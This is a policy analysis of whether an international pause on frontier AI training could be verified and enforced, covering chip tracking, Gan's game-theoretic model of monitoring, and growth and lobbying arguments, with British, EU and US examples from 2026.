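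New chips are the easiest thing to check. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could today track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if tracking failed. Checking could become harder some years from now if less advanced chips became good enough for dangerous training. Someone might then build a secret factory, though it would be easier to spot than the data centres it supplied.

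Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the company that owns them. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's public catalogue of large sites covers only 15% of the total. The million unaccounted-for chips would threaten nobody if they were spread among thousands of small owners, but a single government holding them all would have more than enough for a frontier training run, which Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

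One proposed remedy is to have chips report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a weakness in this method: each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The method also needs newly made chips or an extra processor beside the old ones. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites to count chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, also rates inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

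Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. To find undeclared ones, they would depend on satellites, electricity records, informants and spies. Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what a hospital or hotel has on its roof, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

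Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail, and they find that existing proposals cover it less than the monitoring of known chips. Their 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a government is trying to, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

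### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or only running an existing one. The crudest method is to switch it off and check that it stays off. This works today, but the chips then earn nothing, so most research is on methods that let permitted work continue.

One way to verify a pause resembles financial auditing. The operator logs everything the chips do, inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The work must be rerun on a computer that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider very difficult to arrange. Another approach restricts the connections between groups of chips, because training sends far more data between them than answering users' questions does. They thought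 this needed only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access. A third approach puts a secure processor beside each chip to record or limit its activity. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

More recent work tries to avoid depending on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. The traffic is raw evidence of what the centre did, and inspectors still have to test it against the rules.

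All these methods are most vulnerable to distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together. If it becomes efficient enough, inspectors can no longer ignore small sites. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller sites, limiting memory or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, each of which would make the agreement more intrusive.

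### Checking research

A limit on training would weaken steadily if research continued. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Whistleblower schemes, interviews with researchers and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly, and Scher expects them to be the most effective way to find secret projects. For companies that have declared themselves, he prefers automated review of their code, which could flag forbidden work without revealing trade secrets to a foreign inspector. Most methods for checking research through the chips still need substantial development.

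Several of these have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so a treaty right to inspect does not guarantee that a government will risk a dispute by using it.

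A pause on AI research would be hard to verify because the research needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that about half the new methods in two leading models could have come from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips. No known technique would find every group of chips that small. But researchers report that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the right skills, and governments could keep track of them.

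AI that can do the research itself would remove this last advantage. A secret project would then need chips but few people, so there would be fewer potential informants and no prominent researchers whose absence from universities would be noticed. Scher ends undecided about how hard a research ban would be to verify. That carries some weight because Scher co-wrote the draft treaty that depends on such a ban.

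### Whether AI is easier to hide than nuclear weapons

Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical presence. But this doesn't apply to training the most capable models. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, a training run on 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, and satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw 10. Companies are now planning 1,000-megawatt sites, which couldn't be disguised as ordinary buildings. As of 2026, frontier training is therefore easy to see from space, at least if developers do it the way companies do now.

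This may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years, which is near the limit of what satellites can find. At the fast end, the same drop would take seven months. These rates reflect thousands of people working openly on better methods. Scher guesses that a research ban would cut that effort to between 1% and 10% of its present level, although he calls the figure speculative. The chip limits would therefore need a research ban to stay checkable for more than a year or two.

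Once a dangerous AI model exists, it is harder to verify that it has been destroyed than to verify that a nuclear warhead has. Inspectors can count warheads and watch them being dismantled, but a model is a file, and training leaves copies of it on many machines. The largest open models take up about a terabyte. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Running a model also takes far less equipment than training it, sometimes only a few chips. He concludes that a pause has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, since enforcing a later agreement would mean policing even small computers.

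Nuclear history also shows that rivals will accept intrusive inspections when they are frightened enough. Under START, the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But such treaties are rare. Gan, citing the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, explains that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country's security. This problem would be acute for a data centre that runs both military software and commercial services. Better detection technology would help only if it exposed less of a country's sensitive information.

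### Gan's model of whether discovery comes in time

Even good inspectors are of little use if the cheater wins before they report. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, to examine how long the other side would have to react.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from the leader). Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, 10.6% in the main example, so it helps most when the gap is wide and stops when the follower catches up. If the leader halts, the follower advances at its usual speed at first, then slows as less remains to copy.

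In a simplified version, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and *G* is the gap when the leader stops. Let *u* = *δG*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. The follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months. A lead is usually measured as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which would have been *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months if the leader had kept going. The first time divided by the second is (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is greater than one whenever there is diffusion. Without diffusion, a follower six months behind takes six months to catch up with a paused leader. If diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much as own research, the ratio is 2, and the same follower takes 12 months.

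The factor of two is as much an assumption as a finding. Gan took both the six months and the 12 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion that would connect them, which nobody has measured. The direction of the effect is more certain, and it suggests that China would need longer than its present lag of about seven months to catch up with an American frontier that had stopped moving.

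#### Why the time to respond shrinks

Countries can keep installing chips during a pause on training. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows as its square root, doubling every year. If both countries comply, the gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips. A programme started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, while one started after a year of compliance would need 8.6 months, and one started after two years 5.7. Inspectors who could guarantee finding any cheating within ten months would therefore protect the leader at the beginning of the pause, but no longer do so a year later.

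Gan then asks whether both governments would agree to pay for enough monitoring. Each values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, successful cheating at 3.2, and waiting while the other cheats at 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other side resumes development and the race restarts. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. Reaching that chance requires more intensive monitoring when there is less time to respond. But neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches that limit when the time to respond is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9.

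"Supportable through month 18.9" thus means that, until then, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country less than the pause is worth to it. Later on, the monitoring is still technically possible, but both would refuse to pay for it. Gan describes the date as a boundary for the chosen inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last, and it moves a great deal when the inputs change:

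| Change to the main example | Last month in which a pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

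The values placed on pausing, racing and cheating are invented, as Gan says, and so is the cost of monitoring. The model also counts being overtaken as a defeat in itself. In the same example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, because it has so much more computing power. If the goal is to finish first, the follower has little reason to cheat. The model calculates how much time the leader would have to respond if the follower cheated, but Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated.

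A real government may also want more than a 32% chance of discovering cheating. That chance is enough in the model because it deters a rational rival, but a rival that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. To cut that to one in ten at the start of the pause, a defence ministry would need about six times as much monitoring by Gan's formula, which is more than three times what either country would pay for. Officials could reasonably conclude from this model that a pause is verifiable if they only need to deter cheating, but not if they want to be nearly certain of catching it.

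The time to respond is shrinking only because computing power is growing, so a treaty that also capped chip production would slow or stop the decline. Koopmanschap and Barten find such caps in two of the eight proposals they compare, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cap would hurt chipmakers and everyone who wants to use more of today's AI, and it would make the treaty much broader than a halt on training.

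### Punishing a violation

The draft treaty relies first on diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could go further to disrupt a forbidden project. Barnett says this might mean military force in extreme cases, which leaders might be reluctant to use. He adds that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible when a small country defies the coalition, but much less so between the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons.

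The punishment in Gan's model is milder, because the injured country only resumes development. But fear of AI weakens this threat. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the main example with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating does better to stay paused than to join the race, and the rival, knowing this, is not deterred. The threat starts to work only after about six months of safety research, when racing has become survivable enough, and the cost of monitoring ends the agreement by month 10.4 anyway. A government that takes the danger seriously would need some other penalty to deter cheating.

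Some designers want each party to an agreement to hold a key that can shut down the other's AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no such system exists yet, so the great powers would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

### How an agreement would end

A pause also needs an end point that the parties can verify. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once AI safety researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They expect this might take decades. These conditions closely match the purpose of the pause, but rivals could argue for years about whether they had been met. Everyone could agree on whether a fixed end date had arrived, but its arrival wouldn't show that it was safe to resume, and companies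 would spend the last months preparing to scale up quickly.

Finke looked for a model in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied country may leave. START ran for 15 years, could be extended, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Such clauses have also led to disputes, and many countries still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

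Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties would have time to react if an outsider began to build one. The proposal postpones the hardest decision, but so did the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which bound countries to study the problem before they had agreed on cuts.

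A five-year pause is much longer than Gan's main example could support, even with shared safety research. An earlier restart date would leave less time for cheating, but also less for safety research. Cheaper monitoring or a cap on chips would ease this conflict between verification and the pause's purpose.

### Whether this doubt moved governments

Officials and legislators have said they doubt that a pause could be verified. According to the British chair's summary of the 2023 Bletchley summit, the value of a pause depends on stopping bad actors from getting round it, and British peers have called a moratorium unenforceable. These are stated reasons, however, and a politician who dislikes a pause on other grounds can easily give them too.

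A government that wanted a pause but was held back by this doubt would probably have tried to reduce it by studying the problem, paying for prototypes or proposing trial inspections. Such an effort would produce documents like the 1989 assessment of START. Much of the published work on verifying an AI pause has come from MIRI, which wants a halt, and from other non-profits and academics. In August 2026 Barnett was still urging governments to have their own laboratories work on chip monitoring, to fund outside groups or to place requirements on manufacturers. He described the existing mechanisms as early work that had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Twenty-one months earlier, Scher and Thiergart had estimated that one such device would be ready to install in less than two years, so either they were too optimistic or nobody had made the effort they had in mind.

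This indirect evidence suggests that governments had not paid for a finished system by mid-2026, but they may have funded smaller or secret projects, and advocates of verification tend to consider any budget too small. Public funding would also be hard to interpret. The US government wants to track advanced chips to enforce its export controls, so it could pay for tracking devices without considering a pause. Work that is useful only to rivals who have agreed to limits, such as a data centre that both sides trust or a rehearsal with the other side's inspectors, would be much better evidence that officials took a coordinated pause seriously.

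The diplomacy of late 2026 gives this explanation little support. Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing models, which could be a first step towards verification, but neither government proposed inspecting the other's data centres. When Trump rejected global rules at the APEC summit, he reportedly objected to regulation itself, not to the chance that China would evade it.

The specialists see political will as the main obstacle. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready, and Barnett thinks leaders who would refuse intrusive inspections today might accept them if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. If so, doubt about verification partly results from governments' low concern about AI and is only partly a separate cause of their inaction. People who favour a halt have an interest in blaming political will, but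 the same group of researchers also admits that hidden data centres and secret research remain unsolved problems. Those problems could deter even a worried government from a coordinated pause, but not from pausing its own companies, which it can inspect whenever it likes.

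## Economic growth and innovation as reasons not to pause

A government that trusted every inspector could still refuse a pause because it wanted the economic gains from AI. Officials often mention growth and competition with China in the same speech, but the two motives would lead to different decisions if every rival paused too. A government that feared only losing its lead would then agree to pause, while one that wanted growth would still refuse because a joint pause would delay new AI products for everybody.

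The growth argument has three premises:

- AI will be a main source of economic growth.
- A pause would delay that growth.
- The delay would cost more than the risk that the pause avoids.

Besides citing growth, British ministers, like Chinese officials, could object that a joint pause would keep their country behind the leader in AI. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, the then technology secretary said that Britain ranked third in AI after the United States and China, and that without an AI industry of its own it would "always be beholden to others".

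### How British ministers answered calls for a pause

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government in the House of Lords what plans it had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Such a moratorium would bind Britain's rivals too.

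In her reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not mention a moratorium. She said AI could transform science, public services and economic growth, and that Britain aimed to lead in developing and deploying it. "This is the way that will keep us safest of all," she added. Her examples included a £500 million fund for British AI companies and five zones for new data centres. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported that ministers had used this strategy to dismiss the proposed moratorium.

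Lloyd's answer partly supports the growth explanation. She also said that Britain's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", which matters less if competitors stop as well, though she may have assumed that they would not. And she defended the government's existing approach to danger as the best way to proceed. Under that approach, its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Testing models while companies keep building them is close to the idea behind scaling policies.

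British ministers talk about growth constantly, but when they explicitly rejected a pause, their reason was usually that others would continue developing AI. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), the technology secretary said that trying to "pause AI" would leave the technology "to be exploited by others", whose interests and values were not Britain's. She was not necessarily referring to China, as the next day, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, she complained that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that people on the far left wanted to "give it to foreign countries", according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Neither Kendall's objection nor Narayan's would apply if every country paused.

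In July 2023, two months before the first scaling policy, the UK minister Viscount Camrose told the Lords that the government would protect the public "without holding businesses back" from using AI to strengthen growth. UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* quotes him citing the white paper on AI regulation published that March. Since ministers already held this attitude, scaling policies cannot have caused it.

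The clearest refusal of joint limits came from Trump, who rejected global rules at the APEC summit while promising prosperity and growth.

### How much growth AI has brought so far

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that business investment rose at a rate of 12.7%, investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Most of this money is private, and the Trump administration has helped mainly by making it easier to build, for example through an executive order on federal permits for data centres.

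Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ widely. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) gives 0.4 points for 2025. The estimates cover different periods, and imports probably explain some of the remaining gap. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP).

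The economist Menzie Chinn did this subtraction for the third quarter in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. His figures do not separate the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more domestic labour and materials, so the true net contribution is probably above zero.

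AI also raises and lowers growth indirectly. Excitement about AI has been the main driver of share prices over the past year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that wealthier households have been spending their stock market gains, since wages have risen too slowly to explain the increase in consumption. But the same article says AI projects are taking construction workers and chips from other industries. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

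All these figures describe a boom in building AI infrastructure. They provide little evidence about whether AI makes the rest of the economy more productive, which the first premise requires over the long run, and Slok himself has pointed to limited productivity gains so far. But a finance minister can care a great deal about a boom of this size whatever follows it, so governments have more reason to fear a pause now than they did in 2023.

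### What a halt to training would delay

A pause on frontier training would leave existing models in use. Hospitals, banks and factories that had not yet adopted them could still do so, and companies could keep making them cheaper and building products around them. The pause would delay only the gains that need more capable models and the investment that depends on expecting such models.

Kendall rejected a pause in her speech to the adoption summit, but the speech contains a good argument that a pause would do little harm to Britain's economy. She said that the countries that gain most from a new technology are those that adopt it "the broadest and the deepest", not just those that invent it. If so, most of Britain's growth over the next few years should come from spreading today's models through the economy, and the government could still pursue its goal of the fastest adoption in the G7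 during a pause. Britain would lose more from a pause if its growth depended on inventing the next generation of models, or if today's models proved too unreliable for most work.

The asset manager Invesco also separates adoption from new capabilities. Its *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (September 2026) assesses the American companies' talk of slowing down. In Invesco's view, demand for computing power comes from both improving models and growing adoption, and a real slowdown would threaten only the first. It concludes that current capabilities are enough for a positive economic outlook even if frontier development slows. Invesco also doubted that the companies were serious, so it was not forecasting the effects of a pause it expected.

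The investment boom is more exposed to a pause. Investors have priced in almost uninterrupted progress in models, according to Newsit's *Η Anthropic ζητά «φρένο» στην AI*, a Greek article that draws on Bloomberg. If they stopped expecting it, they could cut spending on chips and data centres long before anyone felt the lack of the delayed models. Yet demand for chips still exceeded supply, and some investors thought a slowdown would give companies time to earn a return on what they had already built.

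The Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day and the chipmaker AMD lost 17.3% after the Democrats won a sweeping victory in the November 2026 midterm elections. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) attributes the fall to fears of closer scrutiny of data centres and slower AI development. This is only weak evidence of how a pause would affect the economy, because one day's prices are a poor measure of economic cost and these investors feared something different from a training pause. A bill introduced in June by the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. That would eventually limit the use of existing models as well, and it would stop the building work that contributes to growth today. Even then, one banker interviewed by NDTV expected capacity already under construction to keep AI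 adoption on track through 2028.

A pause would delay growth, but the length of the delay depends on the type of pause. If only frontier training stopped for a few months, little use of AI would be lost. A long halt to training might end the boom in data-centre construction, and a halt to building data centres could end it immediately.

### Weighing the delay against the risk

Neither Lloyd nor Kendall compared the cost of delay with the risk avoided. As a rough estimate of the cost, if AI adds *x* percentage points a year to growth and a pause of *T* years stops all of it, national income would end up about *xT* per cent below the path it would otherwise have taken, and would stay that far below if growth then resumed at the old rate. This overstates the direct loss, because people would go on using existing models. A six-month pause would cost 0.2% of income at Morningstar's 0.4 points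 and 0.65% at Slok's 1.3 points.

Suppose a catastrophe would end all future income. A pause that costs a share *c* of income in every later year is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about *c*. The six-month pause would have to lower it by between 0.2 and 0.65 percentage points. Many of the researchers who signed calls for a pause put the total risk far higher than that, but the benefit depends on how much of that risk the pause would remove.

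People who favour growth can object to these inputs because AI's past contributions may be a poor guide to its future ones. If AI came to add ten percentage points to annual growth, a six-month delay would cost about 5% of income. A crash in share prices could also cause a recession. Some losses are not financial. Kendall spoke of cures for diseases, and patients would die waiting for them. But AI would have to be far more capable than it is today to add that much growth, so assuming such a high cost of delay also means assuming that continuing is more dangerous. The same applies to the argument about rapid self-improvement.

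The strongest objection is that a pause might not reduce the risk, because developers could use it to prepare a sudden leap, as critics of the 2023 letter feared. This objection is about safety and doesn't depend on valuing growth. The growth argument against a short frontier pause succeeds mainly if its supporters already think that the risk is tiny or that pausing would not reduce it. A government's low estimate of the risk may therefore explain its refusal to pause better than its desire for growth does.

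### What Britain has staked on AI

The British government adopted AI as an industrial policy in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out 50 steps to expand the economy and create jobs. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords a year later that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. Kyle said that in its first year the government had attracted more than £44 billion of investment in British AI.

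AI Growth Zones, one of the plan's main projects, are areas where the government speeds up the building of data centres. Kendall credited them with 15,000 jobs. In September 2025 the government said that a zone in north-east England could attract up to £20 billion. Campaigners at Spotlight on Corruption later obtained official records showing that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money. EuropeanPowell (2026), a critic of the programme who advised on the campaigners' report, adds in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission. Ministers still have a reason to avoid a pause, even where the figures are inflated, because they have promised the jobs in public.

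The £500 million Sovereign AI fund, launched in April 2026, invests in British companies and gives them access to public supercomputers. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Kendall said that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". According to Parallel Parliament, another minister listed the fund's aims to the Lords with control over critical technology first and long-term growth last. One of the fund's first investments was in Ineffable, which Kendall called a "superintelligence company", so the British state now has money in a business that the moratorium Lord Hunt asked about might stop. The investment came after Lloyd's reply and so cannot explain that reply, but it makes a different answer harder to give next time.

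The October 2026 Budget complicates the view that the government is interested mainly in growth. It included more than £700 million for AI, of which over £415 million was for security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from techUK, the industry's trade association. The security money included £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Sovereign AI and some related work received £140 million. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), officials presented security spending as a condition for growth, arguing that businesses will not adopt AI that exposes them to attack. Officials may believe this, but it is also how a government would justify safety spending to a finance ministry.

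Britain's growth minister, Dan Tomlinson, said in November that the country would keep building data centres as "essential infrastructure", according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. American voters had just backed local restrictions on such centres.

### The European Union's turn towards deregulation

The European Union passed the AI Act, a binding law with large fines, in 2024, and then began to loosen it under pressure from a general worry about Europe's economy. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness. That November, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution" in business regulation. The European Commission responded with a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement carried by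 the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the Digital Omnibus on AI to these events.

The EU's AI omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed rules for "high-risk" AI that had been due that August. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister whose country held the EU presidency, called the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The reasons stated in the law are more practical: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

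The EU relaxed rules on using AI more than rules on building the largest models. Developers of general-purpose models must still document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers. The omnibus also added a ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the changes are not wholesale deregulation. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act is too demanding, calls the changes cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only gained time.

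This pattern fits a government that wants growth from AI adoption, and it suggests that such a government can accept some limits on developers. But paperwork burdens developers far less than stopping would, so the AI Act does not show that the EU would accept a pause. The omnibus is also weak evidence that the EU rejected a pause for the sake of growth, because the Commission has made similar packages for farming, chemicals and defence, and would probably have wanted simpler AI rules even if nobody had proposed a pause.

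### Limits that governments have accepted despite the cost

Governments do not always put growth first. Washington's chip export controls cost American companies sales, and Beijing restrained its own technology companies from 2020 to 2022. According to Parallel Parliament, both Lord Hunt and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones recommended the "Warnock approach" in the Lords debate. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a committee on human embryology that reported in 1984. Parliament later followed its advice by licensing embryo research and forbidding it beyond 14 days after fertilisation, which let scientists continue promising work up to a fixed limit.

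These cases show that governments do not refuse every measure that costs money, but economic growth may still help explain why they have not paused AI. Embryo research is one branch of medicine, whereas ministers expect AI to raise output in every industry. China also loosened its controls when its economy weakened, which suggests that concern about growth can end a restriction even if it does not prevent one.

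Growth through AI is not easy to sell to voters either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that NDTV cites, 84% of American voters saw AI as a threat to workers. Kendall acknowledged that a clear majority of the British public expects AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. A government that puts AI-led growth first accepts a political risk, so either its ministers believe in the gains or the businesses that would profit have unusual influence over them.

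### Where the growth explanation works best

The growth explanation is most useful for countries outside the US–China race, which have no lead to protect. Growth is weak in Britain and the EU, and governments there have promised to improve it. Even a country that only uses foreign models would miss the benefits of better ones if those models stopped improving, so it has a reason to dislike a pause that binds everyone.

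The desire for economic growth is a weaker explanation for the timing and form of governments' responses. Governments wanted growth both before and after 2023, so that desire cannot by itself explain why the EU legislated in 2024 and retreated in 2026, or why Britain spent more on AI security as the industry grew. It also does not explain why British officials in 2023 asked companies to prepare for pauses of their own instead of leaving pauses out.

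Scaling policies may have offered a way to reconcile growth with safety. A conditional pause does not restrict development until a model crosses a threshold, so a minister who wanted growth but worried about catastrophe could support one without giving up any investment in the meantime. In that case, ministers refused an immediate pause to protect growth, and scaling policies gave them an alternative.

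## Industry lobbying, and what happened when AI companies asked to slow down

According to the lobbying explanation, governments passed over a pause because AI companies and their investors pressed them to. This requires that the industry opposed a pause, that it had influence over the officials who could have imposed one, and that at least one government would have been more likely to act without that influence. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because a minister who already wants growth or a lead over China agrees with the industry without being lobbied. But a government might want growth from AI either because its own economists expect it or because AI companies have persuaded it.

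Economists call it regulatory capture when a special interest shapes state action for its own benefit. An industry can use its influence to prevent regulation, or its leading firms can obtain rules that burden smaller competitors. The lobbying explanation assumes that AI companies prevented regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more concerned with rules that favor the leading firms, and warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from AI may let the largest companies shape the rules. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that the paper says make capture likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

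*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, though large ones have often exploited existing rules. It also lists other groups that might try to sway an AI regulator because AI threatens their income, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. Some lobbying could therefore favour restrictions on AI.

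### How the industry reaches officials

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbyists and which bills the lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took, so fights over particular bills reveal more about their positions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it judged models by their size and not by how risky their uses were.

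SB 1047 would not have paused AI development, but companies that fought a duty to write safety plans would presumably have fought a moratorium much harder. The case therefore supports the claim that most of the industry opposed a pause. It is weaker evidence that lobbying works, since Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave. It also bears on Evan Hubinger's hope that voluntary scaling policies would lead to binding rules, because several companies that had published their own safety policies opposed the bill, which would have made similar duties binding.

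Companies and their investors also spend on elections, and in the 2026 midterms they backed both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic has given money to a rival group whose candidates want stronger safeguards. Neither group was founded to promote a pause, so a candidate could accept help from either without taking a position on a pause.

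Advice may matter more than money when a proposal is as technical as a pause. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. In July 2023, two months before the first scaling policy, Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he recommended controls on model development, a "testing and auditing regime" and more research on how to measure what models can do. A senator who took this advice would have regulated AI by testing individual models, without a general halt.

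Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An official who consulted the head of a laboratory known for its concern about safety would therefore probably have heard that it was too early for a pause. This advice could be sincere and still have the same effect as lobbying, and it would not appear in a spending disclosure.

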